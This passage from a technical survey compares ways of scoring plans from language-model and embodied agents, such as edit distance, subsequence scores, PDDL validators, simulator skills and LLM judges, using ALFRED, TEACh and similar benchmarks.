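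Open choices also don't help when a plan differs in length from the reference plan. In LLM-Planner's vocabulary, for example, leaving the knife in a closed drawer requires an extra step to open the drawer. Plan A, by contrast, is shorter than the modified reference plan. If x is the table, the agent in the reference plan goes to the table, puts the knife down and goes to the table again. The agent in Plan A is already at the table, so Plan A omits both walks and still doesn't match.

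## Differences in order and in the number of steps

A single extra step can greatly lower a positional score, as Jansen found in some of his mismatched plans. The worst case is an extra step at the start. If an agent makes an unnecessary walk to the sink and then follows the 11-step potato plan exactly, it still leaves a hot slice on the counter, but its plan matches the reference in 0 of 11 positions. If it made the same walk at the end, all 11 positions would match.

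### Lining up the steps first

Researchers usually avoid this problem with one of two measures, edit distance or the longest common subsequence. Edit distance is the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements of steps that turn the agent's plan into the reference plan. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i steps of the agent's plan and the first j steps of the reference. A program fills in a table of these values, starting with the shortest pieces:

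D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j

D(i, j) = D(i − 1, j − 1) if p_i = r_j

D(i, j) = 1 + min(D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1), D(i − 1, j − 1)) otherwise

The three terms in the minimum correspond to deleting, inserting and replacing a step. For plans of m and n steps, the edit distance is D(m, n).

The longest common subsequence is the longest list of steps that appears in both plans in the same order, with gaps allowed. If L(i, j) is its length for the first i and j steps, then

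L(i, 0) = L(0, j) = 0

L(i, j) = L(i − 1, j − 1) + 1 if p_i = r_j, and max(L(i − 1, j), L(i, j − 1)) otherwise

Subsequence score = L(m, n) / max(m, n)

*VirtualHome* (2018), which introduced the simulator of that name, scored plans this way. *STEP* (2026), on robots that work alongside people, still does, but also checks whether the steps are possible and how the final state differs.

The table applies both measures to the potato example and to the plan with the extra walk at the start.

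| | Plan A | Plan B | Reference plus a first walk to the sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional accuracy | 3/11 | 8/11 | 0/11 |
| Edit distance | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Longest common subsequence | 8 steps | 10 steps | 11 steps |
| Subsequence score | 8/11 = 0.73 | 10/11 = 0.91 | 11/12 = 0.92 |
| Task success | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Plan A needs one replacement, (put, knife, counter) for (put, knife, table), and two inserted walks to match the reference. Plan B lacks only the heating step. Both measures reduce the penalty for the extra walk, and Plan A's score rises from 27% when steps are compared by position to 73%. But Plan B still scores higher on both measures, even though it leaves the potato raw.

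### Why the failing plan comes out ahead

Both measures give every step the same weight. Plan B fails two of the four goal conditions because it omits the heating step, while the three knife steps that Plan A changes only free the agent's hand. A scorer could give some steps more weight than others. If omitting the heating step counted as w and every other edit counted as 1, Plan B's distance would be w and Plan A's would still be 3, so Plan A would score better for any w above 3. But the right weight depends on the task, since heating is useless if someone only wants a sliced potato.

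Changing how the scorer counts matching steps doesn't help either. *HELP* (Korchemnyi, Onishchenko and colleagues, 2025) also measures the longest unbroken run of matching steps, which is 5 for Plan A and 8 for Plan B. *EmbodiedBrain* divides the length of the common subsequence by the length of the agent's plan and by the length of the expert's plan. This gives 8/9 and 8/11 for Plan A, and 10/10 and 10/11 for Plan B.

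The same two plans would rank differently if the dataset had stored a different reference plan. If Plan A were the reference, it would have a distance of 0, and Plan B would have a distance of 4 and a subsequence score of 7/10.

People write different plans for the same activity, which suggests how arbitrary a single reference plan can be. *VirtualHome* collected step-by-step programs that people wrote for household activities and compared every pair of programs for the same activity. The average subsequence score was 0.40 for watching television, 0.26 for making coffee and 0.04 for cleaning. Some of this variation reflects different ideas of what the activity involves, especially for cleaning. Still, one sensible plan for making coffee could easily score below 0.3 against another.

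Storing several reference plans for each task partly solves this problem. *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models* (2023) takes the highest subsequence score across all the stored solutions to a task. In *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025) use a planning program to find five of the shortest plans, then compare the model's plan with the closest one. Plan A could well be among the five for the potato task, because no working plan is shorter. But five plans would not cover all the working plans in a kitchen with several counters, potatoes and places for a knife.

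### Which steps have to come first

Many tasks fix the order of some steps and leave the rest open, so their steps form a partial order. *TaPeR* (Röfer, Stepanova and Valada, 2026) gives the example of assembling an electronic device. The battery and the circuit board can be installed in either order, but both must be in place before the robot closes the case.

ALFRED's Pick Two & Place tasks can also be done in more than one order. Suppose the agent has to put two pencils in a drawer, one from the desk and one from the shelf. Leaving out the walks, there are four steps, a pick-up and a put-down for each pencil, which can be arranged in 4! = 24 orders. The agent has to pick up each pencil before putting it down, which leaves 24 / (2 × 2) = 6 orders. It can hold only one object at a time, so it also has to put down one pencil before picking up the other. This leaves two orders, desk pencil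 first or shelf pencil first.

If the expert starts with the desk and the agent starts with the shelf, the agent's plan works just as well. With the walks included, both plans have eight steps:

| Position | Expert | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (go to, desk) | (go to, shelf) |
| 2 | (pick up, pencil, desk) | (pick up, pencil, shelf) |
| 3 | (go to, drawer) | (go to, drawer) |
| 4 | (put, pencil, drawer) | (put, pencil, drawer) |
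| 5 | (go to, shelf) | (go to, desk) |
| 6 | (pick up, pencil, shelf) | (pick up, pencil, desk) |
| 7 | (go to, drawer) | (go to, drawer) |
| 8 | (put, pencil, drawer) | (put, pencil, drawer) |

The edit distance is 4 and the subsequence score is 4/8. An agent that put away the desk pencil and then stopped would get the same scores, although it would leave the other pencil on the shelf.

Some metrics explicitly penalize changes of order. Pourasghari, Sadidpour and Roustaei (2026), in *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark*, weight order at 30% and the content of the steps at 70%. The order score is based on Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of steps in the same order minus the number in reversed order, divided by the total number of pairs. They rescale τ to run from 0 to 1.

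When they shuffled 233 reference plans at random, the average order score fell from 1.000 to 0.531, so the metric clearly detects reordering. But it treats any new order as worse, including one that works. Take a task with a book and a pencil, where the expert moves the book first:

| Agent's order | Reversed pairs | Rescaled τ | Total score | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil first, then book | 4 of 6 | 1/3 | 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.80 | Yes |
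| Puts the book down before picking it up | 1 of 6 | 5/6 | 0.7 + 0.3 × 5/6 = 0.95 | No |

On a set of eight correct and eight incorrect plans, the metric separated the two groups better without its order component. Pourasghari and colleagues point out that few of the incorrect plans had only ordering errors, so this test provides little evidence about whether order matters.

#### Accepting every order that works

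A scorer could instead store a list of which steps must come before others, and accept any order consistent with it. *LOGIV* (2026) builds such a list automatically from a working plan. For each precondition of a step, it finds the most recent earlier step that made the precondition true and links the two. For example, it links picking up a pencil to putting that pencil down, because the first step makes the second possible.

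This is complicated by the agent being able to hold only one object at a time. In the expert's plan, the agent can pick up the second pencil only because it has put down the first. If a scorer enforces this link, it accepts only the expert's order. Without the link, it accepts all six orders, including four that require the agent to hold both pencils at once. The agent can start with either pencil but must put it down before picking up the other, and a list of "before" pairs can't express that. *LOGIV* warns that other orders consistent with its links may not work, and checks the order during execution. A scorer would similarly have to track what the agent is holding.

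*PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) checks each of its 100,000 household instructions with a small program instead of a stored plan. The program checks which facts become true during the episode and in what order. For example, one instruction is to put the toys in the toy box and then set the plants on the shelf next to each other. Its program requires the toys to come before the plants, but either toy can come first, and so can either plant. With two toys and two plants, it therefore accepts 2 × 2 = 4 of the 24 possible orders. This method depends on each program being correct. Chang and colleagues had a language model write the programs and found a high error rate, especially in the rules about order, so people corrected the first 1,000 by hand.

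The steps of the potato task can be ordered in almost only one way, so a scorer that accepted every valid order would still reject Plan A. Without the walks, the task has six steps that must come in this sequence: pick up the knife, cut, put the knife down, pick up a slice, heat it, put it on the counter. Plan A has all six in that sequence. A scorer that also ignored walks and accepted any suitable place for the knife would accept Plan A and reject Plan B. This would be fair if the controller adds the necessary walks itself. The scorer would still need a rule for extra steps, since some are harmless and others can't be undone.

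### Similarity and success on TEACh

A study on a related dataset shows how far edit distance and success can diverge for real models. *TEACh* (Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues, 2021) recorded 3,047 sessions in which two people completed a chore in AI2-THOR, the simulator that ALFRED uses. A "Commander", who knew the task and could look up where objects were, communicated by typed chat with a "Follower", who controlled the robot. The 12 task types range from watering a plant to preparing breakfast. The demonstrations include mistakes and corrections because people gave them.

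In one of the dataset's tests, an agent receives the chat and actions up to some point in a session and has to continue from there. It succeeds if it makes all the relevant changes to objects that the Follower made in the next segment.

In *Multimodal Contextualized Plan Prediction for Embodied Task Completion* (2023), İnan, Padmakumar and colleagues trained models to write plans for this test. Each step pairs an action with a class of object, such as (Pickup, Mug), and the plans contain no walking steps. In what they call direct execution, a rule-based controller walks to the nearest object of that class and tries the action. The simplest model, BART, reads only the chat and writes its whole plan at once. The other three are versions of the Episodic Transformer (E.T.), which also receives images and chooses one step at a time. The "Hierarchical" version uses its chosen action to help choose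 the object, and the "Mask" version replaces impossible actions, such as picking up a sink. The table gives the results for direct execution in unseen validation rooms.

| Model | Edit distance | Distance ÷ reference length | Distance ÷ length of own plan | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART (text only) | 5.78 | 1.56 | 1.42 | 7.51% |
| E.T. | 39.89 | 18.20 | 0.95 | 15.58% |
| E.T. Hierarchical | 41.91 | 19.24 | 0.94 | 16.23% |
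| E.T. + Mask | 43.48 | 19.68 | 0.95 | 17.81% |

Across the four models, the lower the edit distance, the less often the model succeeded, although a lower distance should mean a better plan. BART's plans were by far the closest to the Follower's, yet it succeeded less than half as often as E.T. + Mask. The main text of the paper gives distances of 4.87 for BART and 49.43 for E.T. + Mask and labels them as unseen, but the appendix shows that they are for seen rooms. The pattern is the same in seen rooms, where BART succeeded 11.26% of the time and E.T. + Mask 15.23%.

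This happened because the E.T. models never learned when to stop. They kept adding steps until the controller ended the episode, after 30 failed steps or 100 steps in total. In one example, the only remaining step was to slice some bread. E.T. sliced it, then repeatedly picked it up and put it down. Each extra step added 1 to the edit distance. When İnan and colleagues gave the controller extra help, such as opening a closed container before reaching into it, E.T.'s success rose to 18.74%. Its edit distance also rose, to 47.21, because episodes ran longer before reaching 30 failures.

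Dividing the distance by the length of the model's own plan puts the E.T. models ahead of BART, but this doesn't really solve the problem. The edit distance between two plans can't exceed the length of the longer one, so a plan that is far too long can't score worse than 1. If the reference is a single step, a plan with that step followed by 19 useless ones scores 19/20, or 0.95. A plan with 20 useless steps scores only slightly worse, at 1.

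However, the high distances did reveal a real fault. When asked to put newspapers on a side table, the E.T. models did so and then picked a newspaper up again. Unnecessary actions like this would make a robot a nuisance even when they don't undo its work. A separate measure seems better for detecting them, such as the one in *EMMOE* (2025) that tests whether an agent ends the task at the right moment. Researchers can then distinguish a planner that misunderstands the task from one that completes it but keeps acting.

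İnan and colleagues also ran the Followers' own plans through the controller. These plans have an edit distance of 0 by definition, but they succeeded in only 56–69% of validation tasks, depending on the rooms and on whether the controller had extra help. Success rose to 71–80% when the plans specified the exact object instead of its class, so some failures occurred because a step like (Pickup, Mug) could refer to any mug. Many of the other failures came from execution, particularly from putting things down on crowded surfaces.

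### When the demonstrator is a poor model

Min, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Copy the Teacher*, argue that researchers should not train agents to imitate the TEACh demonstrations or score them by what the demonstrator did, because people explore, get bored and play around. They found that 36% of the segments in unseen validation rooms included an unnecessary change that counted towards success. For example, if the Follower made coffee and left the machine on, an agent that made coffee and switched the machine off would fail. About 31% of the demonstrations contained actions that cancelled out, such as putting an object down and immediately picking it up again.

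E.T., which learns by imitating demonstrations, performed cancelling actions even more than people did. It did so in 48% of unseen tasks, sometimes ten or more times in a row. FILM, an agent that first works out the type of task and then follows a more abstract plan, did so in none of them.

Min and colleagues then compared success on segments with success on whole tasks, which doesn't depend on the demonstrator's detours. The table shows results for unseen validation rooms.

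| Agent | One segment | Whole task |
|---|---|---|
| E.T. | 7.8% | 0.5% |
| FILM | 10.2% | 2.9% |

FILM's success rate is 1.3 times E.T.'s on segments and almost 6 times on whole tasks. Min and colleagues conclude that the segment test overstates how well imitation works. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of imitation, because whole tasks are longer and FILM also builds a map of the room, which could help more on a long task. The count of cancelling actions is more direct evidence that E.T. had learned the demonstrators' bad habits.

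The study did not test edit distance, but the argument also applies to it. An agent that skips a pointless pick-up and put-down would be two edits away from the reference plan. ALFRED's expert is a program, so its plans probably contain fewer such steps, although the trip to the counter with the knife is similar.

*VirtualHome* provides some evidence that training a model to get closer to reference programs can reduce the share of its programs that run. Its plan-writing model first learned to predict the next step of a reference program. Further training with the subsequence score as a reward raised its average score from 0.729 to 0.767, but the share of programs that the simulator could run fell from 38.6% to 35.5%. Adding a small reward for programs that ran raised the figures to 0.774 and 39.8%. These changes are all modest.

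### What similarity scores are good for

*HELP* deliberately leaves out success rates, because a perfect plan can still fail when the robot drops something or the simulator's physics interferes. The Followers' plans on TEACh support this point. But *HELP* also says that exact match would equal the success rate if every action worked perfectly. Plan A is a counterexample, because it would succeed even though its exact match is 0.

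Partial credit can also show differences that exact match hides. Korchemnyi and colleagues compared their planner with two older methods on 812 ALFRED tasks in unseen rooms.

| Planner | Exact match | Subsequence score |
|---|---|---|
| HELP | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| InnerMonologue | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| ProgPrompt | 0.12 | 0.26 |

The two older methods, ProgPrompt and InnerMonologue, have almost the same exact-match score, but by the subsequence score InnerMonologue's plans had much more in common with the expert's. Some of this gap may come from having the names of the objects, since InnerMonologue received a description of the scene and ProgPrompt did not.

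*VirtualHome* also checked its score against human judgement. Five people rated each of 40 animated programs, ten from each of four score ranges between 0.5 and 1, and their ratings broadly agreed with the score. This is reasonable evidence that a large difference in score usually reflects a difference people would recognise. It doesn't show that the score can rank two plans as close as 0.73 and 0.91, and none of the programs scored below 0.5.

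Similarity is the right measure when a plan is meant to resemble another. *Bootstrapping Human-Like Planning via LLMs* (2025) uses edit distance to test how closely a model's action sequences follow those that people wrote. For other purposes, a breakdown of the differences is often more useful than a single number. *VerifyLLM* (2025) counts missing steps, extra steps and ordering errors separately. Plan B would still have fewer errors than Plan A, but a researcher would see that its missing step was cooking the potato.

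Armony and colleagues defend graded scores on the grounds that a success rate treats all failed plans alike, nearly right or hopeless. Plan B, for example, is nearly right, because inserting one step would fix it. Edit distance makes more sense as an estimate of how much repair a failed plan needs than as a test of whether a plan works. Plan A needs no repair, so its distance of 3 only measures how much it differs from the way the expert did the task.

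## Checking by logic or simulation whether a different plan works

A researcher can check whether Plan A cooks the potato without comparing it to the expert's plan. One way is to apply PDDL rules to the plan step by step, tracking how each step changes the kitchen. Another is to run the steps in the simulator with ready-made skills, so that errors in the agent's own vision or controller can't make the plan fail. Both methods require the room's starting state and the goal conditions.

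### What a plan validator does

A plan validator checks by logic whether a plan's steps are possible and reach the goal. Validating a plan is much easier than finding one, which requires a search. The validator starts with a list of facts about the room and updates it after each step, using the action's PDDL effects. If a step's precondition is missing from the list, the plan fails at that step. Otherwise, the plan passes if the final list contains every fact in the goal.

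The table shows Plan A checked with simplified rules that treat a slice as a sliced potato. At the start, the knife and the whole potato are on the table and the agent's hand is empty.

| Step of Plan A | Preconditions | Facts added | Facts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. (go to, table) | none | agent at table | agent at start |
| 2. (pick up, knife, table) | agent at table, knife on table, hand empty | holding knife | knife on table, hand empty |
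| 3. (slice, potato, table) | agent at table, potato on table, holding knife | potato sliced | potato whole |
| 4. (put, knife, table) | agent at table, holding knife | knife on table, hand empty | holding knife |
| 5. (pick up, potato slice, table) | agent at table, potato on table, potato sliced, hand empty | holding potato | potato on table, hand empty |
| 6. (go to, microwave) | none | agent at microwave | agent at table |
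| 7. (heat, potato slice, microwave) | agent at microwave, holding potato | potato hot | none |
| 8. (go to, counter) | none | agent at counter | agent at microwave |
| 9. (put, potato slice, counter) | agent at counter, holding potato | potato on counter, hand empty | holding potato |

Plan A passes because every precondition holds when its step comes up, and the final list includes the facts that the potato is sliced, hot and on the counter. All of Plan B's steps are possible too, but the list never includes "potato hot", so Plan B fails the goal test. The eight-step plan from FF's easier kitchen, in which the agent never puts the knife down, fails before the goal test because "hand empty" is missing when the agent reaches for the slice. A researcher can see from this which step went wrong and why.

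A validator needs specific objects, but a plan from a language model usually contains only object classes. In a kitchen with two tables, for example, (pick up, knife, table) doesn't specify which table. ALFRED's reference plans include object identifiers, but for a language model's plan, something has to fill in the objects before the check can start, a step the table omits.

### Two scores for the same plans

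Levy and Karpas scored the same predictions by exact match and by whether each yielded a valid plan. Before scoring, they checked the reference plans with VAL, a plan validator that Howey, Long and Fox described in 2004, and dropped the tasks whose reference plans failed under Levy and Karpas's own PDDL rules.

ALFRED's unseen validation set has 821 directives, and their version keeps 682. They don't report how many of the 139 missing directives were dropped because VAL rejected their plans. If most were, VAL rejected the plans for roughly one directive in six, even though those plans had already worked in the simulator. The error would then probably be in the PDDL version of the rules, not in the plans.

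Levy and Karpas then trained two language models, GPT-2 and T5, to turn a goal sentence into a "plan template", a high-level plan that names only classes of objects. T5 has an encoder, a separate component that processes the whole input before the model starts writing. In some tests the models also received relations describing the scene, such as "on tomato table".

Because a template has no specific objects, Levy and Karpas passed it to a planning program as a set of constraints. For example, the template "go to table, pick up apple table" requires a plan of exactly two steps, "go to" and then "pick up", with a table, an apple and a table in the right slots. The planner searches for specific objects that fit these constraints and reach the stored goal. If it finds none, it tries the model's next-best template, up to a limit of five. The prediction counts as valid if any of them works.

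The table shows the results in percent.

| Model | Input | Matches the reference plan | Yields a valid plan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Goal sentence | 32 | 78 | 46 |
| GPT-2 | Goal sentence and scene | 46 | 89 | 43 |
| T5 | Goal sentence | 29 | 72 | 43 |
| T5 | Goal sentence and scene | 57 | 91 | 34 |
| T5 | Scene only | 4 | 13 | 9 |

Because of the five attempts, we can't safely conclude that exact match wrongly rejected 34% of T5's plans in its best condition. Suppose a knife could be on the table, on the counter or in the sink, and the model has no scene information. It can't know where the knife is, but it can write one template for each place, and the planner will find the one that works. This probably explains part of GPT-2's jump from 32% to 78%. An agent in a real kitchen would have to check the places one by one until it found the knife.

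The results limit how often exact match could have rejected a template that works. A template that matches a reference plan must be valid, because Levy and Karpas had already removed the reference plans that failed. If they computed exact match on the model's first template, between 57% and 91% of T5's first templates would have worked, and exact match would have wrongly rejected between 0% and 34% of all first templates. The paper doesn't report the figure needed to narrow these ranges.

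The planner also had a complete description of the room, and it chose the objects. If the template was "go to counter" and there were three counters, the planner could pick the one with the knife on it. So the 91% measures T5 and this planner together.

Despite these caveats, the comparison between the two models is useful. GPT-2 scored higher on both exact match and validity when the models had only the goal sentence, and T5 scored higher on both when they also had the scene. But T5's lead with the scene was 11 points on exact match and only 2 points on validity, or about 14 of the 682 directives. Adding the scene raised T5's exact match by 28 points and its validity by 19. Exact match may have exaggerated both differences, although the five attempts could also have hidden some of T5's advantage.

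#### Who supplies the goal

The validity scores above use the goal stored with each task. Levy and Karpas also had the models predict the goal and checked whether the plans reached that predicted goal. When T5 was given scene information but not the task, its plans reached the stored goal 13% of the time and the predicted goal 59% of the time. They suggest that T5 may have predicted easier goals.

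T5 predicted goals much better when it had both the goal sentence and the scene, getting the complete goal right 85% of the time. But it could go badly wrong on unfamiliar wording. For "Put any type of cutlery on the counter", it predicted a sliced spoon in a cup on the counter. A validator using that goal would reject a plan that simply put a fork on the counter. This matters outside ALFRED, where there may be no stored goal and someone might use a language model to write one.

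### Running the steps with ready-made skills

A simulator can test a high-level plan if someone supplies skills that carry out each step. *LoTa-Bench* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) does this for ALFRED. A language model picks one step at a time from a fixed list of 214, such as "find an apple" or "open the fridge", and the simulator executes it. EB-ALFRED, the ALFRED-based part of *EmbodiedBench*, extends the LoTa-Bench simulator and adds images. *AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026) also uses AI2-THOR, but with new tasks, such as making toast and serving it on a plate.

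| | LoTa-Bench | EB-ALFRED | AsgardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 208 from ALFRED in the main tests | 300 from ALFRED | 108 new tasks |
| What the model sees | No images | The current image | Images from before and after its last action |
| Feedback on a failed step | None in the standard test | That it failed, and possibly why | Only that it failed |
| When the goal counts as reached | If it holds after the last step | As soon as it holds | As soon as it holds |
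| Limit on steps | A fixed maximum | 30 | At most twice a known solution, or 20 if that is more |

All three score a task by its goal conditions, so Plan A can pass. In LoTa-Bench's vocabulary it would run roughly as follows:

1. find a knife, pick up the knife, find a potato, slice the potato
2. find a dining table, put down the knife
3. find a potato, pick up the potato
4. find a microwave, open it, put down the potato, close it, turn it on, turn it off, open it
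5. find a potato, pick up the potato, close the microwave
6. find a counter top, put down the potato

That makes 20 actions, which would leave ten to spare under EB-ALFRED's limit.

#### What the skills do for the model

The "find" action replaces both searching and walking. Choi and colleagues assume that the agent already knows where everything is, so "find a potato" takes it straight to a potato, or to the nearest one if there are several. When the agent puts an object down, the object goes onto the last receptacle the agent visited.

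*RoboAgent* compares EB-ALFRED with ALFWorld, another benchmark built from ALFRED's tasks. In ALFWorld, an agent can go only to large fixed receptacles, so to find a cup it has to guess which cabinet to look in. But heating, cooling and cleaning are easier in ALFWorld because each is a single action. A planner could therefore do well on one benchmark and poorly on the other with the same understanding of household tasks.

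In AsgardBench, "find" moves the agent to a suitable position and brings the object into view. If the object is in a closed container, the agent ends up in front of the container and still has to open it. If the agent tries to put a mug in a cabinet that turns out to be full, the "put" skill moves on to the other cabinets, walking to each and opening it if necessary.

These skills make it possible to test planning without a good controller, but they also limit which planning mistakes can show up. A model that can't search a kitchen has an easier time when "find" does the searching. In EB-ALFRED, GPT-4o scored about as well without images as with them, so success there is weak evidence that a model can use images.

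#### Repairs to the tasks and the simulator

LoTa-Bench left out Pick Two & Place tasks because its planner couldn't distinguish two objects of the same class. EB-ALFRED brought these tasks back by numbering the objects, so a model can write "find a cabinet_2". The number of available actions in EB-ALFRED depends on the room and ranges from 171 to 298.

*EmbodiedBench* also describes a fault in the older simulator's "put down" action. It sometimes left an object on top of the sink instead of inside it, so a correct plan could fail. Other tasks were impossible because the instruction had the word "potato" when the goal involved a tomato. The EB-ALFRED team corrected such instructions by hand and fixed bugs in the simulator. Scores from before and after these repairs are not comparable, even for the same model and type of task.

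Some of ALFRED's mismatches remain in the worked examples that LoTa-Bench gives the language model before it plans. In one, the instruction is to put a spoon in the sink, but the plan fetches a ladle. In another, the instruction is to put a chilled slice of cabbage in the bin, and the agent leaves the knife in the fridge. Jansen's GPT-2 learned the same odd habit from the expert plans. Copying it no longer raises a model's score, but doesn't lower it either, because the program checks only the goal.

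Tupini and colleagues avoided many ambiguities by changing the rooms. They removed duplicate objects, so that "pick up the vase" could mean only one vase, and nudged slices apart because a sliced lettuce looked almost whole. Then a program with full knowledge of the room tried to complete each task, and they discarded the arrangements in which it failed. As with ALFRED's expert, the program's solution shows that a task is possible, but a model doesn't have to copy it. The solution's length does affect the time limit. If it has 20 steps, a model gets 30, and up to 40 if it keeps trying new objects or completing new parts of the task.

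### What a model learns from a failed step

In LoTa-Bench's standard test, the model chooses each step without feedback on whether the last one worked. If it fails to pick up the knife, it still tries to slice the potato. The test checks a plan much as a validator does, except that a failed step doesn't end the run.

Choi and colleagues also tried a version that gave the model feedback, for example that an object was not visible because it was in a closed container. With this feedback and three extra worked examples, the larger of two LLaMA 2 models completed 50 of 208 tasks, up from 45. The smaller one fell from 44 to 37. These changes are small, but they suggest that a model must be fairly capable to make use of an error message.

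EB-ALFRED normally reports why an action failed, for example that the agent can't pick something up because it is already holding an object. Without this feedback, GPT-4o completed about five fewer of 50 basic tasks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about four fewer.

Tupini and colleagues object that such messages can give the model information it should work out itself. For example, a model that reads "Mug must be in the SinkBasin to clean" no longer has to detect where the mug is. Their standard test therefore reports only success or failure. At each turn, the model writes a plan for the rest of the task, the simulator executes only the first step, and the model revises the plan based on the result. They compared three levels of feedback and also tested the most detailed level without images. The table shows the median success rates of four models in percent.

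| Model | No feedback | Success or failure | Reason for failure | Reason for failure, no images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 55.2 | 68.8 | 66.4 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 26.9 | 32.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| GLM-4.6V | 23.1 | 30.6 | 36.1 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4o | 21.3 | 23.4 | 41.2 | 8.6 |

GPT-4o came last of the four models with success-or-failure feedback, but overtook both Qwen3-VL and GLM-4.6V when the feedback included reasons. The type of feedback therefore changed the ranking, although the tasks and goal conditions stayed the same. Qwen3-VL even did slightly better with reasons and no images than with images and success-or-failure feedback, which supports the objection. Kimi-K2.5 is a counterexample, since it did much worse without images and gained nothing from the reasons. Tupini and colleagues ran the most expensive models only with success-or-failure feedback, so it isn't clear how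 much the strongest ones would have gained from reasons.

Feedback helps much more with planning mistakes that make a step fail than with those that don't. Suppose a model's plan omits putting the knife down. The attempt to pick up the slice fails, the simulator reports that the agent's hand is full, and the model can add the missing step. The episode succeeds even though the original plan was impossible. If the plan omits heating the slice, as in Plan B, no step fails, so the model gets no message and has to find the omission by itself.

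Such omissions are common. In the sample of GPT-4o's failures on EB-ALFRED, 23% involved missing steps, and in 13% the model stopped because it wrongly assumed it had finished. The feedback may have already helped the model fix many of the mistakes that do produce an error.

### Where the checks go wrong

A validator checks a plan only against the facts in its model of the room. The simplified rules above let the agent put the potato on the counter whenever it is standing there holding the potato. If plates cover the whole counter, the plan still passes the validator but fails in the simulator. Choi and colleagues sorted 162 failures by GPT-3 and attributed 15 of them, about 9%, to a lack of physical understanding, such as trying to put something on a table that was already full. A PDDL model could include a fact for "counter has space", but someone would have to work out whether it is true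 for each object and arrangement.

Simulators also simplify reality. Choi and colleagues point out that in ALFRED an object always counts as clean once it has been in water in the sink. A plan that briefly dips a greasy pan in water would pass, even though the pan would still be greasy in a real kitchen.

The same plan can also succeed in one simulator and fail in another. For *RoboAgent*'s training data, its developers converted expert plans for about 21,000 instructions and ran them in ALFWorld and a version of EB-ALFRED's environment, using the simulator's own information in place of the agent's vision. About 16,000 succeeded. *RoboAgent* gives two main reasons for the failures. Some plans weren't feasible under the new simulator's rules (in ALFWorld, for instance, heating something often fails if the microwave is open), and some runs hit the step limit because the developers had added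 random exploration. The paper doesn't separate the two, so the share of plans that failed only because of the change in simulator could be much less than a quarter.

Simulation can also give different results on different runs. Tupini and colleagues saw noticeable variation even when they set the models to give their most likely answer, and attributed it to randomness in both AI2-THOR and the models. They reported medians over several runs for most models. A validator returns the same result every time, so it is better for detecting small differences between plans, provided its rules are right.

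#### Skills that rescue a bad plan

The simulator can also accept a plan that wouldn't work without help. If a model's plan puts a mug in an open cabinet that is full, and has no step involving another cabinet, AsgardBench's "put" skill can still complete the task, but the skill supplies part of the solution. Levy and Karpas's planner gives similar help when it chooses among three counters.

This is reasonable if the robot that will use the plan has the same skills. A person who says "put the mug in the cabinet" would expect a competent helper to try another cabinet if the first didn't work. But the result applies only to robots with those skills, so a plan that passes in AsgardBench could fail with a controller that follows each step literally.

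Ending the episode as soon as the goal is met also helps the model. The E.T. models on TEACh put newspapers on a side table and then picked one up again. In EB-ALFRED or AsgardBench, the episode would have ended in success before they picked it up. LoTa-Bench checks the goal after the model's last step, so the model also has to stop at the right point.

#### Side effects that nobody listed

Like ALFRED's official score, checks by logic or simulation don't penalize damage that the goal doesn't mention. In Levy and Karpas's example, the task is to put a whole tomato on the table, but the goal only requires a tomato on a table, so a plan that slices the tomato first also passes. They suggest a more conservative PDDL model that would protect an object's basic attributes. A researcher could do this by adding "tomato whole" to the goal, but would have to leave it out for tasks that involve slicing.

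AsgardBench includes a standard list of such conditions for every kitchen task. At the end, the coffee machine, toaster, stove burner and tap must be off, and the microwave and fridge must be closed. Unlike in ALFRED, an agent that serves a potato correctly but leaves the microwave open fails. The six conditions don't cover what is inside the fridge, so an agent can meet them all even if it leaves a dirty knife there.

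## Language models as judges of plans

An LLM judge is a language model asked to decide whether a plan is correct. It needs only text, whereas a plan validator needs PDDL rules for the kitchen and a simulator needs skills to carry out each step. A researcher puts the task, the plan and usually the reference plan into a prompt, and the model returns a verdict. It may accept "couch" for "sofa", or a different but equally good order of steps, without anyone writing a rule for either case. It can also be wrong, so researchers need to check its verdicts.

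Many robotics tasks have several right answers, which is one reason to use a judge. In *ALRM*, Gaboardi dos Santos, Khadraoui and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models as planners for a robot arm that moves objects around a table. The arm can carry out the instruction "Move all objects to the basket" in any order, so the researchers considered it misleading to compare a plan with a single stored sequence.

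Three language models grade each plan. Each model gets the instruction, the reference sequence and the planner's sequence. It returns 2 if the plan completes every subtask, 1 if it completes at least one but not all, and 0 if it completes none. The final score is the one that at least two models give. If all three disagree, the final score is the average of 0, 1 and 2, which is 1.

ALRM's "success rate" is the average score as a percentage of the maximum, so it includes partial credit. When the planners wrote their actions as computer code, Gemini 2.5 Pro got a score of 2 on 25 of 54 instructions and a score of 1 on the other 29. Its success rate was therefore

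(25 × 2 + 29 × 1) / (54 × 2) = 73.1%

although it fully solved only 25 of 54, or 46.3%. ALFRED's task success would count only the fully solved tasks.

Gaboardi dos Santos and colleagues cite earlier research on judging computer code to support their method, but they don't compare their judges' scores with human ratings. They ran the experiments in a lightweight simulation where any correctly formatted movement succeeds, so the scores can't be checked against physical outcomes either.

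### What the judge gets and what it returns

The judge's instructions determine how far a plan may differ from the reference. *From Intent to Execution* (Athrey, Pishehvar and colleagues, 2026) studies plans that assign software tools to the parts of a request. It uses a judge because measures of word overlap gave low scores to plans that split or merged steps. But the judge accepts a plan only if every step matches the reference in meaning and order, and it also returns the share of positions that match. A plan that splits one step into two therefore still fails, so the judge mainly helps when a plan words the same steps differently.

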